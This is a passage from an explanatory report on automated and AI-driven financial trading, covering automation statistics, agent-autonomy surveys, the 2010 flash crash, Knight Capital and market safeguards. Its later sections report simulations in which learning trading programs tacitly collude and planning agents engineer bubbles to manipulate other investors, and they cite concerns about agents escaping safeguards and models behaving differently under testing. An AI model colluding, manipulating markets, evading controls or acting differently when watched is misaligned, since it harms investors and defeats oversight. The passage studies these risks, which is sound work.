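Careful counts for other markets are also several years old, and each uses its own definition. The Congressional Research Service estimated the share for American stocks in 2016. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2015) is by economists at the US futures regulator. *FX Execution Algorithms and Market Functioning* (Bank for International Settlements [BIS], 2020) covers currencies and comes from the institution that serves the world's central banks. *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets* (Harkrader and Puglia, 2020), from the US Federal Reserve, covers government bonds.

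| Market | Period | What the source counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | about 2016 | Volume traded by high-frequency firms | about 55% | Congressional Research Service |
| US currency futures | 2012–2014 | Volume with an automated order on at least one side | almost 80% | Haynes and Roberts |
| US interest-rate futures | 2012–2014 | Same | 67% | Haynes and Roberts |
| US farm-product futures | 2012–2014 | Same | 38% | Haynes and Roberts |
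| Currencies for immediate delivery | 2020 | Turnover handled by programs that split orders | 10–20% | BIS |
| US government bonds, electronic trading between dealers | 2019 | Volume of firms that trade fast with their own money | 61% | Harkrader and Puglia |

Counting every trade with a program on "at least one side" gives a much higher figure than counting the orders programs send. If programs sent 55% of all orders and met other orders at random, both sides would be human in only 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of trades, and a program would take part in the other 80%. The figure for currencies is low because it covers only programs that carry out a customer's order, and leaves out those that banks and fast traders use to set their prices. On EBS, a large electronic currency market, algorithms submitted around 70% of orders, according to *Downsized FX Markets* (Moore, Schrimpf and Sushko, 2016).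 The figure for government bonds leaves out trades between dealers and their customers, many of which people still arrange.

All of these counts include any trade that a program carried out. When the pension fund's program sells its shares in several hundred pieces, every piece counts as automated, although a person decided to sell. A market could be 100% automated by this measure while people still chose every company they invested in. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking the share of major decisions that AI makes, which the trading statistics don't measure.

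### What firms allow AI to do

Surveys of AI come closer to measuring how much machines decide. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance. About 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

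The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October 2026 and added questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had agents that supported human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that could act but needed approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades or making payments.

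The two 2% figures measure different things, so they don't show that nothing changed in two years. The 2024 figure is a share of uses, and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, about two out of 105. A firm with 50 harmless assistants and one highly autonomous agent would count in full towards the 2026 figure, though only 2% of its uses would be autonomous. The regulators also cautioned that the two editions differed in respondents and scope.

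Neither edition contains much information about the fastest traders. In 2024, 87 of the 118 respondents were banks or insurers. Each firm also counts equally, although a single large market maker may trade more shares than dozens of insurers combined. And a firm may not consider a program with two fixed rules to be AI. So programs can already carry out most trades in these markets even though hardly any respondents expect to let AI agents trade.

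The same gap explains reports about the largest firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Some of their uses of AI sound modest. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that, at a New York conference in October 2026, the market maker Citadel Securities described AI that flags internal projects at risk of trouble, and Bridgewater described AI that suggests research questions.

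British firms have delegated more to their suppliers than to AI agents. Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, 凤凰网 reports. In 2024, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because of systems they had not built. A person who must approve such a system's recommendations is formally in the loop but may have little basis for refusing them.

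Surveys elsewhere report more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. If autonomy includes acting within predefined rules, at least 46% of the British firms qualify too. The gap between the two surveys would still be wide, but nobody can say how much of it reflects a real difference, because they didn't put the same questions to the same kinds of firm.

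The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 628 organizations in 151 jurisdictions, 352 of them financial firms. Of the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were still running pilots and 23% that had gone further. Four of their five most common uses of AI were in the back office, such as process automation and software engineering. So far, then, firms have mostly delegated paperwork and coding to newer AI. But 81% of them expected the industry to achieve agentic AI in a meaningful way by 2030.

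Established institutions also worried more than their regulators about losing human oversight and about "collective forgetting" (60% against 42%). The lawyer Kerry Berchem explains in *An eye on AI in financial services* that collective forgetting means people no longer remember how to step in by hand, which they might need to do in a crisis. Losing that skill would make a task hard to take back, and the people closest to the work seem to fear this most. However, the survey did not test whether anyone had forgotten anything.

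### Are agentic traders far off?

Many traders think AI agents are a long way from replacing them, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, November 20, 2026). Relationships matter, for example, when a fund wants to sell a large block of a rarely traded bond. There is often no order book for such a sale, so the fund calls a few dealers and has to trust them not to spread the news before it is done. An agent could call the dealers, but it would have no record of past favors to draw on.

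People with no trading job to protect also worry about rogue agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some American banks were restricting their own agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still played a limited part in the functions the financial system depends on, and pointed out that nobody has settled who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

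Roger Burkhardt, in *Leading the Last Human-Only Trading Desk*, expects a faster change. He thinks teams of agents will increasingly do the tasks that firms now give junior traders, such as researching trades for a client. He is the chief technology officer of Broadridge, a financial technology company, so he has as much stake in his forecast as the traders have in theirs. Both forecasts can come true, because firms could keep senior people in charge of every trade for years and still stop training their successors.

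The traders are probably right about the next year, given how few British firms plan to let agents trade. Their reasons are a weaker guide to 2030. Lack of trust and unclear liability hold firms back, as does the need for relationships in some markets. The first two obstacles could disappear quickly if controls improved or one successful firm took the risk. Rivals would then face the choice that market makers faced twenty years ago.

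### Why firms handed over the earlier decisions

Rules and market design partly explain why so much trading is automated. In 2001 American stock exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents. Offers spread out over more prices, with fewer shares at each, so a large order had to be split into more pieces than a person could comfortably manage. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation NMS, which stops a trading venue from ignoring a better price on another exchange. The rule protects only quotes that a computer can accept immediately, so other venues could ignore a quote that needed a person's response.

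Programs were also cheaper than people. Byrnes (2017) reported in *As Goldman Embraces Automation, Even the Masters of the Universe Are Threatened* that Goldman Sachs employed 600 traders on its American share desk in New York in 2000 and two by 2017. By then the bank had about 200 computer engineers supporting its trading programs. It had replaced nearly all of the desk's traders with programs and engineers, and could not easily have gone back to trading by hand.

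Market makers automated more for speed than to save on wages. Suppose bad news makes a share worth $49.90 while a market maker's offer to buy at $49.98 is still standing. The market maker tries to cancel the offer before other fast firms can sell at that price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) shows that if N equally fast firms react, one to cancel and the rest to sell, the market maker is too late with probability (N − 1)/N, because the exchange handles their messages one at a time. With six firms, it loses five times out of six. A person cancelling by hand would lose every time. The market maker must recover these losses by quoting a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which raises costs for other investors.

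The three economists measured such a race. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. When one moves first, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Competition shortened the typical price gap from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011. The typical profit per contract stayed about the same, so firms still had a reason to spend money on becoming faster. One company laid a cable between the two cities at a cost of about $300 million, which cut a message's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

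This is the race between two rivals with real money at stake, and most of the spending bought only an advantage over someone else. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, so human traders were already too slow for the typical gap in 2005. From then on machines were overtaking other machines, so the race does not show people losing ground to machines during those years.

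Races were even faster on the London Stock Exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used 43 days of the exchange's message records from 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these records include orders that arrived too late, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. Each of the 100 largest British shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

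An average race was worth only half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Averaged over all trades, races cost about 0.005% of the money changing hands, which would be $250 on the pension fund's $5 million share sale. The researchers estimated that races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

### Cheaper trades

Investors have still gained from automation. If competition between programs moves the best offers to buy and sell from $49.98 and $50.02 to $49.99 and $50.01, a seller who accepts the best offer to buy gets an extra cent a share. This would be worth up to $1,000 to the pension fund, four times the cost of the races.

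Those spreads are invented, but *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found a real effect of this kind. Narrower spreads might themselves attract trading programs, so the researchers needed a change that made algorithmic trading easier for reasons unrelated to spreads. They used the New York Stock Exchange's switch to updating its published quotes automatically, which began in 2003 and replaced manual updates by clerks. The exchange switched different shares at different times over several months, so the researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not yet. Algorithmic trading increased after the switch, and trading in large companies' shares became cheaper. The researchers found no clear effect for small companies.

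Trading can cost less than it did under human traders and still cost more than necessary. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that a market design without speed races would lower the cost of trading by a further 17%. Firms that delegated trading to machines to cut costs did lower their own costs, and their customers also benefited when trading shares of large companies, although part of the saving went into the race for speed.

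The savings also depend on market makers staying in the market. After the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes, the best prices improved, but fewer shares were available at them. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied years when prices were mostly rising, and left open whether programs would supply liquidity as well in a turbulent or falling market.

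## What happens when trading programs react to one another?

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, many trading programs stopped offering to buy and sell while the market was falling. American share prices dropped by more than 5% in about five minutes and then recovered, and no news explained either move. Traders call this a flash crash, a very fast price collapse driven mostly by automated orders and often followed by a fast recovery.

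### The crash of May 6, 2010

The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official account, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a Chicago futures contract that tracks the S&P 500.

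The company used a program much like the pension fund's, set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. The pension fund's trader had also set a minimum price, but the company set no limit on price or time.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they seldom hold large positions, so they soon sold them again, often to one another. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then raise the volume to 20,000 a minute by trading with one another, the program sells 1,800, although no additional investor wants to own any. By 2:45 the real program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

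*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, describes how the buyers disappeared. In the morning, the E-mini's order book contained offers to buy about 100,000 contracts. That number fell to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40, and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. Traders who watched only the offers nearest to the current price had little warning, because those offers stayed stable for most of the afternoon. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell stayed narrow even while prices plunged.

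At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far. Buyers came back as soon as trading resumed, and the contract gained nearly 4% in three minutes, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange.

Many individual shares fell most sharply after the E-mini had begun to recover. SEC staff interviewed the firms that normally supply liquidity in shares and learned that many had cut back or stopped. Some had reached their own limits on losses or positions. Others couldn't tell whether prices were really falling that fast or their data were wrong. With so few offers to buy left, shares in the consulting company Accenture went from about $40 to one cent in three minutes, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% when, Berman noted, buyers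 across the entire market could not come up with $25 million to buy them at that price. The loss reached 36% before the price rebounded.

Prices recovered largely automatically, and most were back to normal shortly after 3:00. By then, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, many of them from small investors' stop-loss orders. People decided afterwards who would bear the losses. According to the SEC, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of these trades, so an investor whose $40 share had sold for $16 got it back, but one whose share had sold for $17 did not.

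### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, the obvious suspects in the crash, followed the same pattern of buying and selling while prices collapsed as they had on ordinary days. Slower market makers did change their behavior. The study used confidential records that showed which account had made each E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. Together, these intermediaries never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

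So the fast programs traded as they normally did, but this did not steady the market. A traditional market maker buys when others are selling, whereas the fast traders often did the reverse and bought just before a price rose. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of all purchases in which the buyer accepted the seller's price, but 58% of the last hundred contract purchases before the price went up. Berman drew a similar conclusion about shares. The 17 high-frequency firms that the SEC examined took about as much liquidity as they supplied, and they became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45.

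Five years later American authorities also blamed a person, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best price, where nobody was likely to accept them, and moved them whenever the market moved. On the day of the crash it changed its orders more than 81,000 times. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell in the E-mini's order book, and traders who saw them could have concluded that heavy selling was coming.

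Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, and admitted that the orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He could have faced centuries in prison, but a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention because he had helped the government find other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

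His admission did not settle whether the orders caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders were the cause. They found that offers as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and that the official explanation, a very large sale in an already nervous market, fitted the data.

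The timing gives neither side strong evidence. Sarao switched the program off at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall. But more than half of the mid-afternoon offers to buy had already disappeared by then, so the spoofing could have driven some buyers away before it stopped. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other programs may have reacted to imbalances deep in the order book, and that nobody can now rule this out.

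In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest another contributing cause. Traders who profit from price gaps between Chicago and New York normally spread selling pressure over both markets. If they stop, a large seller in Chicago has to rely on Chicago buyers alone.

These explanations are compatible, since a large sale, false orders and a broken link between markets could all have reduced the number of willing buyers. Finding out what happened was very hard. The SEC needed three months just to assemble the records of share trading, and outside researchers have no access to the programs that were running. Nobody understood what all the programs would do together, though each owner may have fully understood their own.

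### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its systems malfunctioned and responded to 212 small customer orders with more than four million trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

The system split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on the system's servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders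 with that signal reached the server without the new software, Power Peg started running without the counter that would have stopped it.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a computer sent them 97 automatic e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alarms. Once trading began, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But exceeding the limit did not stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not show what the limit was.

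Technicians suspected the new software and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too. After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 per second of trading. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, eleven months later.

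The SEC pointed out that Knight could have avoided the episode if a second technician had checked the installation. No such check was available in 2010. Apart from Sarao's, the programs involved did roughly what their owners wanted, including the one that sold 75,000 contracts. The problem was how the programs affected one another, and no single firm was responsible for that.

The two cases also call for opposite responses. Knight needed to disconnect its system at once because every minute of delay cost it money, and a kill switch would have saved it. In the flash crash of 2010, many firms did disconnect, often because their own safety limits required it, and prices fell further because fewer buyers remained. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but when many did so at different moments, they removed the liquidity that the others relied on. A kill switch in every firm might therefore have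 deepened that crash.

### How one fall causes the next

A simple calculation shows why small differences between markets can decide whether a fall stays small. Suppose that each fall in price triggers sales that cause a further fall k times as large. A 1% shock then leads to another fall of k percent, then one of k² percent, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total in percent is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

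| k | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 | no limit |

When k = 1, each fall is as large as the one before, and the price keeps dropping until something outside the loop stops it, such as a trading pause or a buyer who thinks the shares are cheap.

The total grows slowly at first and then very fast as k rises. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the fall, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall. The danger of a high k becomes visible only when a larger shock arrives. On a calm day nobody would notice it, because even if k is 0.9, a shock of 0.1% ends as a fall of 1%, which is not unusual for a share.

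The value of k depends on how many traders sell after a fall, how many buy, and how far each trade moves the price. Suppose there are 100 funds of equal size, and each sale lowers the price by 0.02% while each purchase raises it by the same amount. If each fund has built its own model, a 1% fall might lead 35 funds to sell and 10 to buy. The 25 more sales than purchases lower the price by another 0.5%, so k is 0.5.

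Suppose that many of the funds replace their own models with one from the same supplier that recommends selling after a fall. If 47 funds sell and two buy, the 45 net sales lower the price by 0.9%. The same 1% shock then leads to a total fall of 10% instead of 2%. Every fund may have chosen the best model on the market, and none of them can see from its own results that k has changed.

Sharing a model can also lower k. If the popular model recommended buying after a fall, so that 47 funds bought and two sold, k would be −0.9 and a 1% shock would shrink to about half a percent. But the market would then depend on a single model being right. British financial firms already buy more than half of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers, so such dependence could develop without anyone planning it.

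Market makers can also raise k by withdrawing, even if there are no new sellers. If half of them withdraw and each sale moves the price by 0.04% instead of 0.02%, k for the original, varied group of funds rises from 0.5 to 1. This is closer to what happened in 2010, when the offers to buy disappeared.

Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, expects AI to make traders more alike and markets more fragile. In *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024) argued that human traders disagree partly because each can take in only so much information. Advanced models could absorb all available data, and once firms agreed on which design worked best, they would have little reason to pay for an unusual one. Hall called this an intuition and a future risk, and granted that AI traders might turn out to be as varied as people.

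The speech also gives a small example of how people leave a market. Early in his career, Hall and his colleagues competed to be the first to trade on new employment figures. Programs became better at it, investors moved their money to them, and now "there is no sensible human" who would try. Hall thinks the same could happen to traders who judge what a company is worth. Programs would then replace people in the slower decisions that matter for gradual disempowerment, as well as in tasks that depend on speed.

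Trading programs that use the same model can also make the same mistakes. Hall cites an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda in a way people couldn't see, and an AI model confidently identified it as a gibbon. Similarly, a tiny change in prices might switch a trading model from buying to heavy selling. If one fund used that model, others would trade against it and profit from the error. If half the market used it, too few others would be left to stop the fall. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, says that markets can produce sensible prices even when traders are foolish, as long as their errors are independent, but that learning programs with similar data or the same underlying model may all err in the same direction.

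### Programs that learn to collude

Everyone soon wants a crash to end. Trading programs could also settle into an arrangement that benefits their owners and costs everyone else money. Suppose two speculators know that a share now trading at $50 will soon be worth $52, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by ten cents. The table shows what each can earn.

| Shares each speculator buys | Price they pay | Profit |
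|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | $51.00 | $5,000 each |
| 7,500 and 5,000 | $51.25 | $5,625 and $3,750 |
| about 6,667 each | $51.33 | about $4,444 each |

The two speculators make the most money together if each buys only 5,000 shares. But each would gain by secretly buying more, and competition leads both to buy about 6,667. This benefits other investors, because those who sell get $51.33 instead of $51 and the price better reflects what the share is worth. An agreement between the speculators to buy less would be collusion, and laws against market abuse are mostly designed to catch people who make such agreements.

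Programs can reach the same result without any agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied speculators who know something about an asset's value that others do not. They worked out mathematically when such speculators could collude, then ran simulations with programs in the speculators' place. The programs used reinforcement learning, meaning they tried different trades and came to favor those that had earned the most. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they still learned to trade too cautiously on their information and made more profit than competition would have allowed. The market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

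The programs got there in two ways. In the first, they learned to punish aggressive trading. Each program traded cautiously as long as the price stayed where cautious trading would leave it. If the price moved further, which suggested that a rival had traded aggressively, the program traded heavily for a while, and the rival lost more than it had gained. Two rivals who keep meeting can restrain each other from delegating too much in the same way, but here the restraint harms everyone else. The punishment works only if other people's trades do not move the price so much that the programs cannot detect aggressive trading.

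When prices were too noisy for punishment to work, the programs colluded through what the three economists call "artificial stupidity". A program might place a large order and lose money because unrelated trades happened to move the price against it. It would then rate large orders as bad and stop placing them, so it would never get the results that could correct the rating. If it had been lucky instead, it would have placed more large orders, and their results would soon have corrected its rating. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and because large orders are riskier, programs are especially likely to give them up. When all the programs learn in this way, they all place smaller orders and profit as a result.

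This second route would be particularly awkward for a regulator, because there is no threat or sophisticated strategy to find in the code. Several firms have just bought similar learning software. Making the programs smarter might remove the stupidity, but it could also make them better at punishing one another.

Market makers' programs may do something similar. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which learning programs competed as market makers and settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than full competition would produce. This could erase some of the savings that automation has brought to investors.

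It is less certain how soon real programs could learn to collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two companies that repeatedly set prices for competing products. A newer type of learning program could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, which would take 200 years at one round per trading day but little more than two trading days at one round per second. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments severe enough that neither could gain by undercutting the other for one round. However, the simulated companies faced steady demand and a single rival, while programs in financial markets face changing demand and many rivals. By the time a program has learned how its rivals behave, their behavior may have changed.

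### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs in these simulations reacted to what had paid off before. Newer AI agents can plan by considering how a trade will change their later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, also by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, examines what planning would do to a market with three kinds of participants: a few informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and traders who bet against wrong prices but have limited money.

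The speculators can profit from this without any news about the asset. They buy heavily at the same time, which raises the price and attracts trend followers, whose purchases push it up further. Then the speculators sell to them, and the price collapses. The speculators can also do the reverse, selling heavily and then buying at the lower price. In terms of the earlier example, the trend followers create a feedback loop with a positive k, and the speculators have a reason to start it deliberately.

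Goldstein (2026) told a central bank conference that AI speculators that could plan learned to coordinate, creating bubbles by trading aggressively together and then causing crash-like reversals when they sold. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), an article from the business school where Dou and Goldstein work, describes this as manipulation of the trend followers.

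People have used such schemes for centuries, but human manipulators usually need to trust one another, and they can go to prison if their messages are discovered. In the simulations, each program learned its part alone, and its owner might honestly believe that it was simply good at predicting prices. Hall has become more specific about these dangers since his 2024 speech. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his November 2026 warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity.

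The evidence for planned bubbles comes from a model whose assumptions make them possible. The scheme would lose money if there were no trend followers, or if traders with unlimited money bet against every wrong price. Real markets do contain trend followers, some of them programs with fixed rules, but the simulations cannot show whether there are enough of them, and few enough traders betting against them, for the scheme to profit.

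### Do language models follow the herd?

The colluding programs started with no knowledge and learned everything by trial and error. Trading agents built on large language models start with a great deal of knowledge from human writing and behave differently. Economists have been particularly interested in whether these agents herd, meaning that many make the same move at the same time.

In the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models take part in trading experiments that other economists had earlier run with people. Each trader received private information about an asset and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed earlier traders less often than people had. If the result carries over to real markets, AI advice could prevent some of the bubbles that arise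 when investors copy one another.

But an experiment of this kind gives each trader different information, so traders who ignore one another will make different trades. In a real market, 50 funds might give the same language model the same news report at the same moment. All 50 copies could then sell without looking at what the others were doing. Hansen and Lee's result is reassuring about imitation, but k depends on how many funds sell, whatever their reasons, so it could still be high in a market of copies that ignore one another.

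Other experiments with language models have produced bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had AI agents trade in a simulated market that matched their orders together at a single price. The agents expected recent price changes to continue. They also showed the disposition effect, a human tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Prices followed patterns that economists had found in experiments in the 1980s, in which human traders pushed prices far above what an asset was worth. Changing the agents' instructions changed the size of the bubbles.

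This does not contradict the Federal Reserve study, because a trader can ignore other individuals' choices and still expect a rising price to keep rising. The effect of instructions may be the more important finding, since it gives the owners of such agents a way to make them safer. It also means that a sentence in widely used instructions could influence a whole market, even if its writer never thought about bubbles.

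*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI investors that learn by trial and error with language models in a simulation where each investor decided whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Withdrawals can force a fund to sell assets at bad prices, and the investors who stay bear the cost, so each has a reason to leave if the others are likely to. The investors that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but they withdrew too often when the fund's assets might default, which made the fund more fragile. The language models understood the structure of the problem better but disagreed about what would happen, so their behavior was harder to predict.

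In these experiments, whether AI made markets more stable depended on the type of AI, its instructions and the information it received, so a regulator can't answer that question for AI in general. Disagreement among language models would make it harder for investors to coordinate on staying in a sound fund, but in the example with 100 funds, disagreement keeps k low.

### Why the crashes were short

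The flash crash was over in little more than half an hour, and Knight's faulty program ran for 45 minutes. Nobody wanted either outcome, and in both cases people regained control the same day. Kirilenko and colleagues warn against treating the 2010 crash as a freak event. The market for US government bonds had a flash event in October 2014, and they suggest that such disruptions may be part of a "new normal".

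Prices recovered in 2010 because some investors still cared what a company was worth, not just how its price had moved in the last few seconds. Slides on the Kirilenko study, *The Flash Crash*, say these buyers "eventually stepped in and pushed prices up". In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to these slower investors. The crash was short partly because programs had not taken over every kind of decision.

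People at banks and funds still make most decisions about what to own. If similar AI agents made those decisions instead, fewer investors might have an independent reason to buy during a crash. On the other hand, a good AI investor could have recognized within a second that Procter & Gamble was a bargain at a 23% discount, while the people in charge of other programs were still wondering whether their data were right. So AI could make such crashes shorter or longer, depending on how much the agents differ.

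Collusion would not end by itself in the same way. An investor who receives $51 for a share instead of $51.33 sees no crash and has no trade to cancel, and may even be pleased that selling costs less than it did when humans did the trading. The unwanted outcomes in real markets have been dramatic and brief, while collusion, which could last for years unnoticed, has so far appeared mainly in simulations, where the economists could calculate the competitive price and compare.

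## Can people still stop a market run by machines?

People can stop an electronic market and have done so many times. Several organizations share this power, and most use it through automatic rules because a person would usually be too slow.

| Restraint | Who holds it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | The broker or trading firm | Before an order reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | The firm or the exchange | While a program is trading |
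| Halt in one share | The exchange that lists it | Within seconds of a sharp move |
| Halt of the whole market | All the exchanges together | Once an index has fallen by a set amount |
| Cancelled trades | The exchanges | Afterwards, often the same day |
| Emergency purchases | The central bank | Usually days into a crisis |

### Checks inside the firm

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without checking them. The SEC banned this in November 2010 with its market access rule. A broker must now control software that rejects an order if it would break a credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. Nobody looks at the order, because the check takes a fraction of a second. People exercise control earlier, by choosing the limits, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the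 rule.

The SEC's market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's faulty program ran for 45 minutes. Knight paid $12 million in the first penalty under the rule. But even a limit that works covers only one firm. The company that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010 meant to sell that many, so a check for mistakes would probably have let the order through.

European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 also cover how firms build and supervise their programs. A firm must test a program away from the live market before using it and check that its systems could handle twice the peak message traffic of the past six months. Its staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. A program that has repeated the same strategy a set number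 of times must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on.

A test of this kind might well have exposed Knight's missing counter. It is much less likely to show how a program will behave among hundreds of others, because no firm has copies of its rivals' programs to test against. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use (Breeden, 2026). If that applies to trading agents, a firm could run every required test and still learn little about what its agent will do with real money.

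### The trader who passed 711 warnings

Britain kept the European rules when it left the EU, and they applied to Citigroup's London office on May 2, 2022. That morning a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulators that later fined the bank, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, and the software built a basket worth $444 billion.

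A window then opened with 711 warning messages. It displayed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling. Other checks, which the trader could not override, blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that was supposed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe by the time the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by as much as 8%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid £61.6 million in fines.

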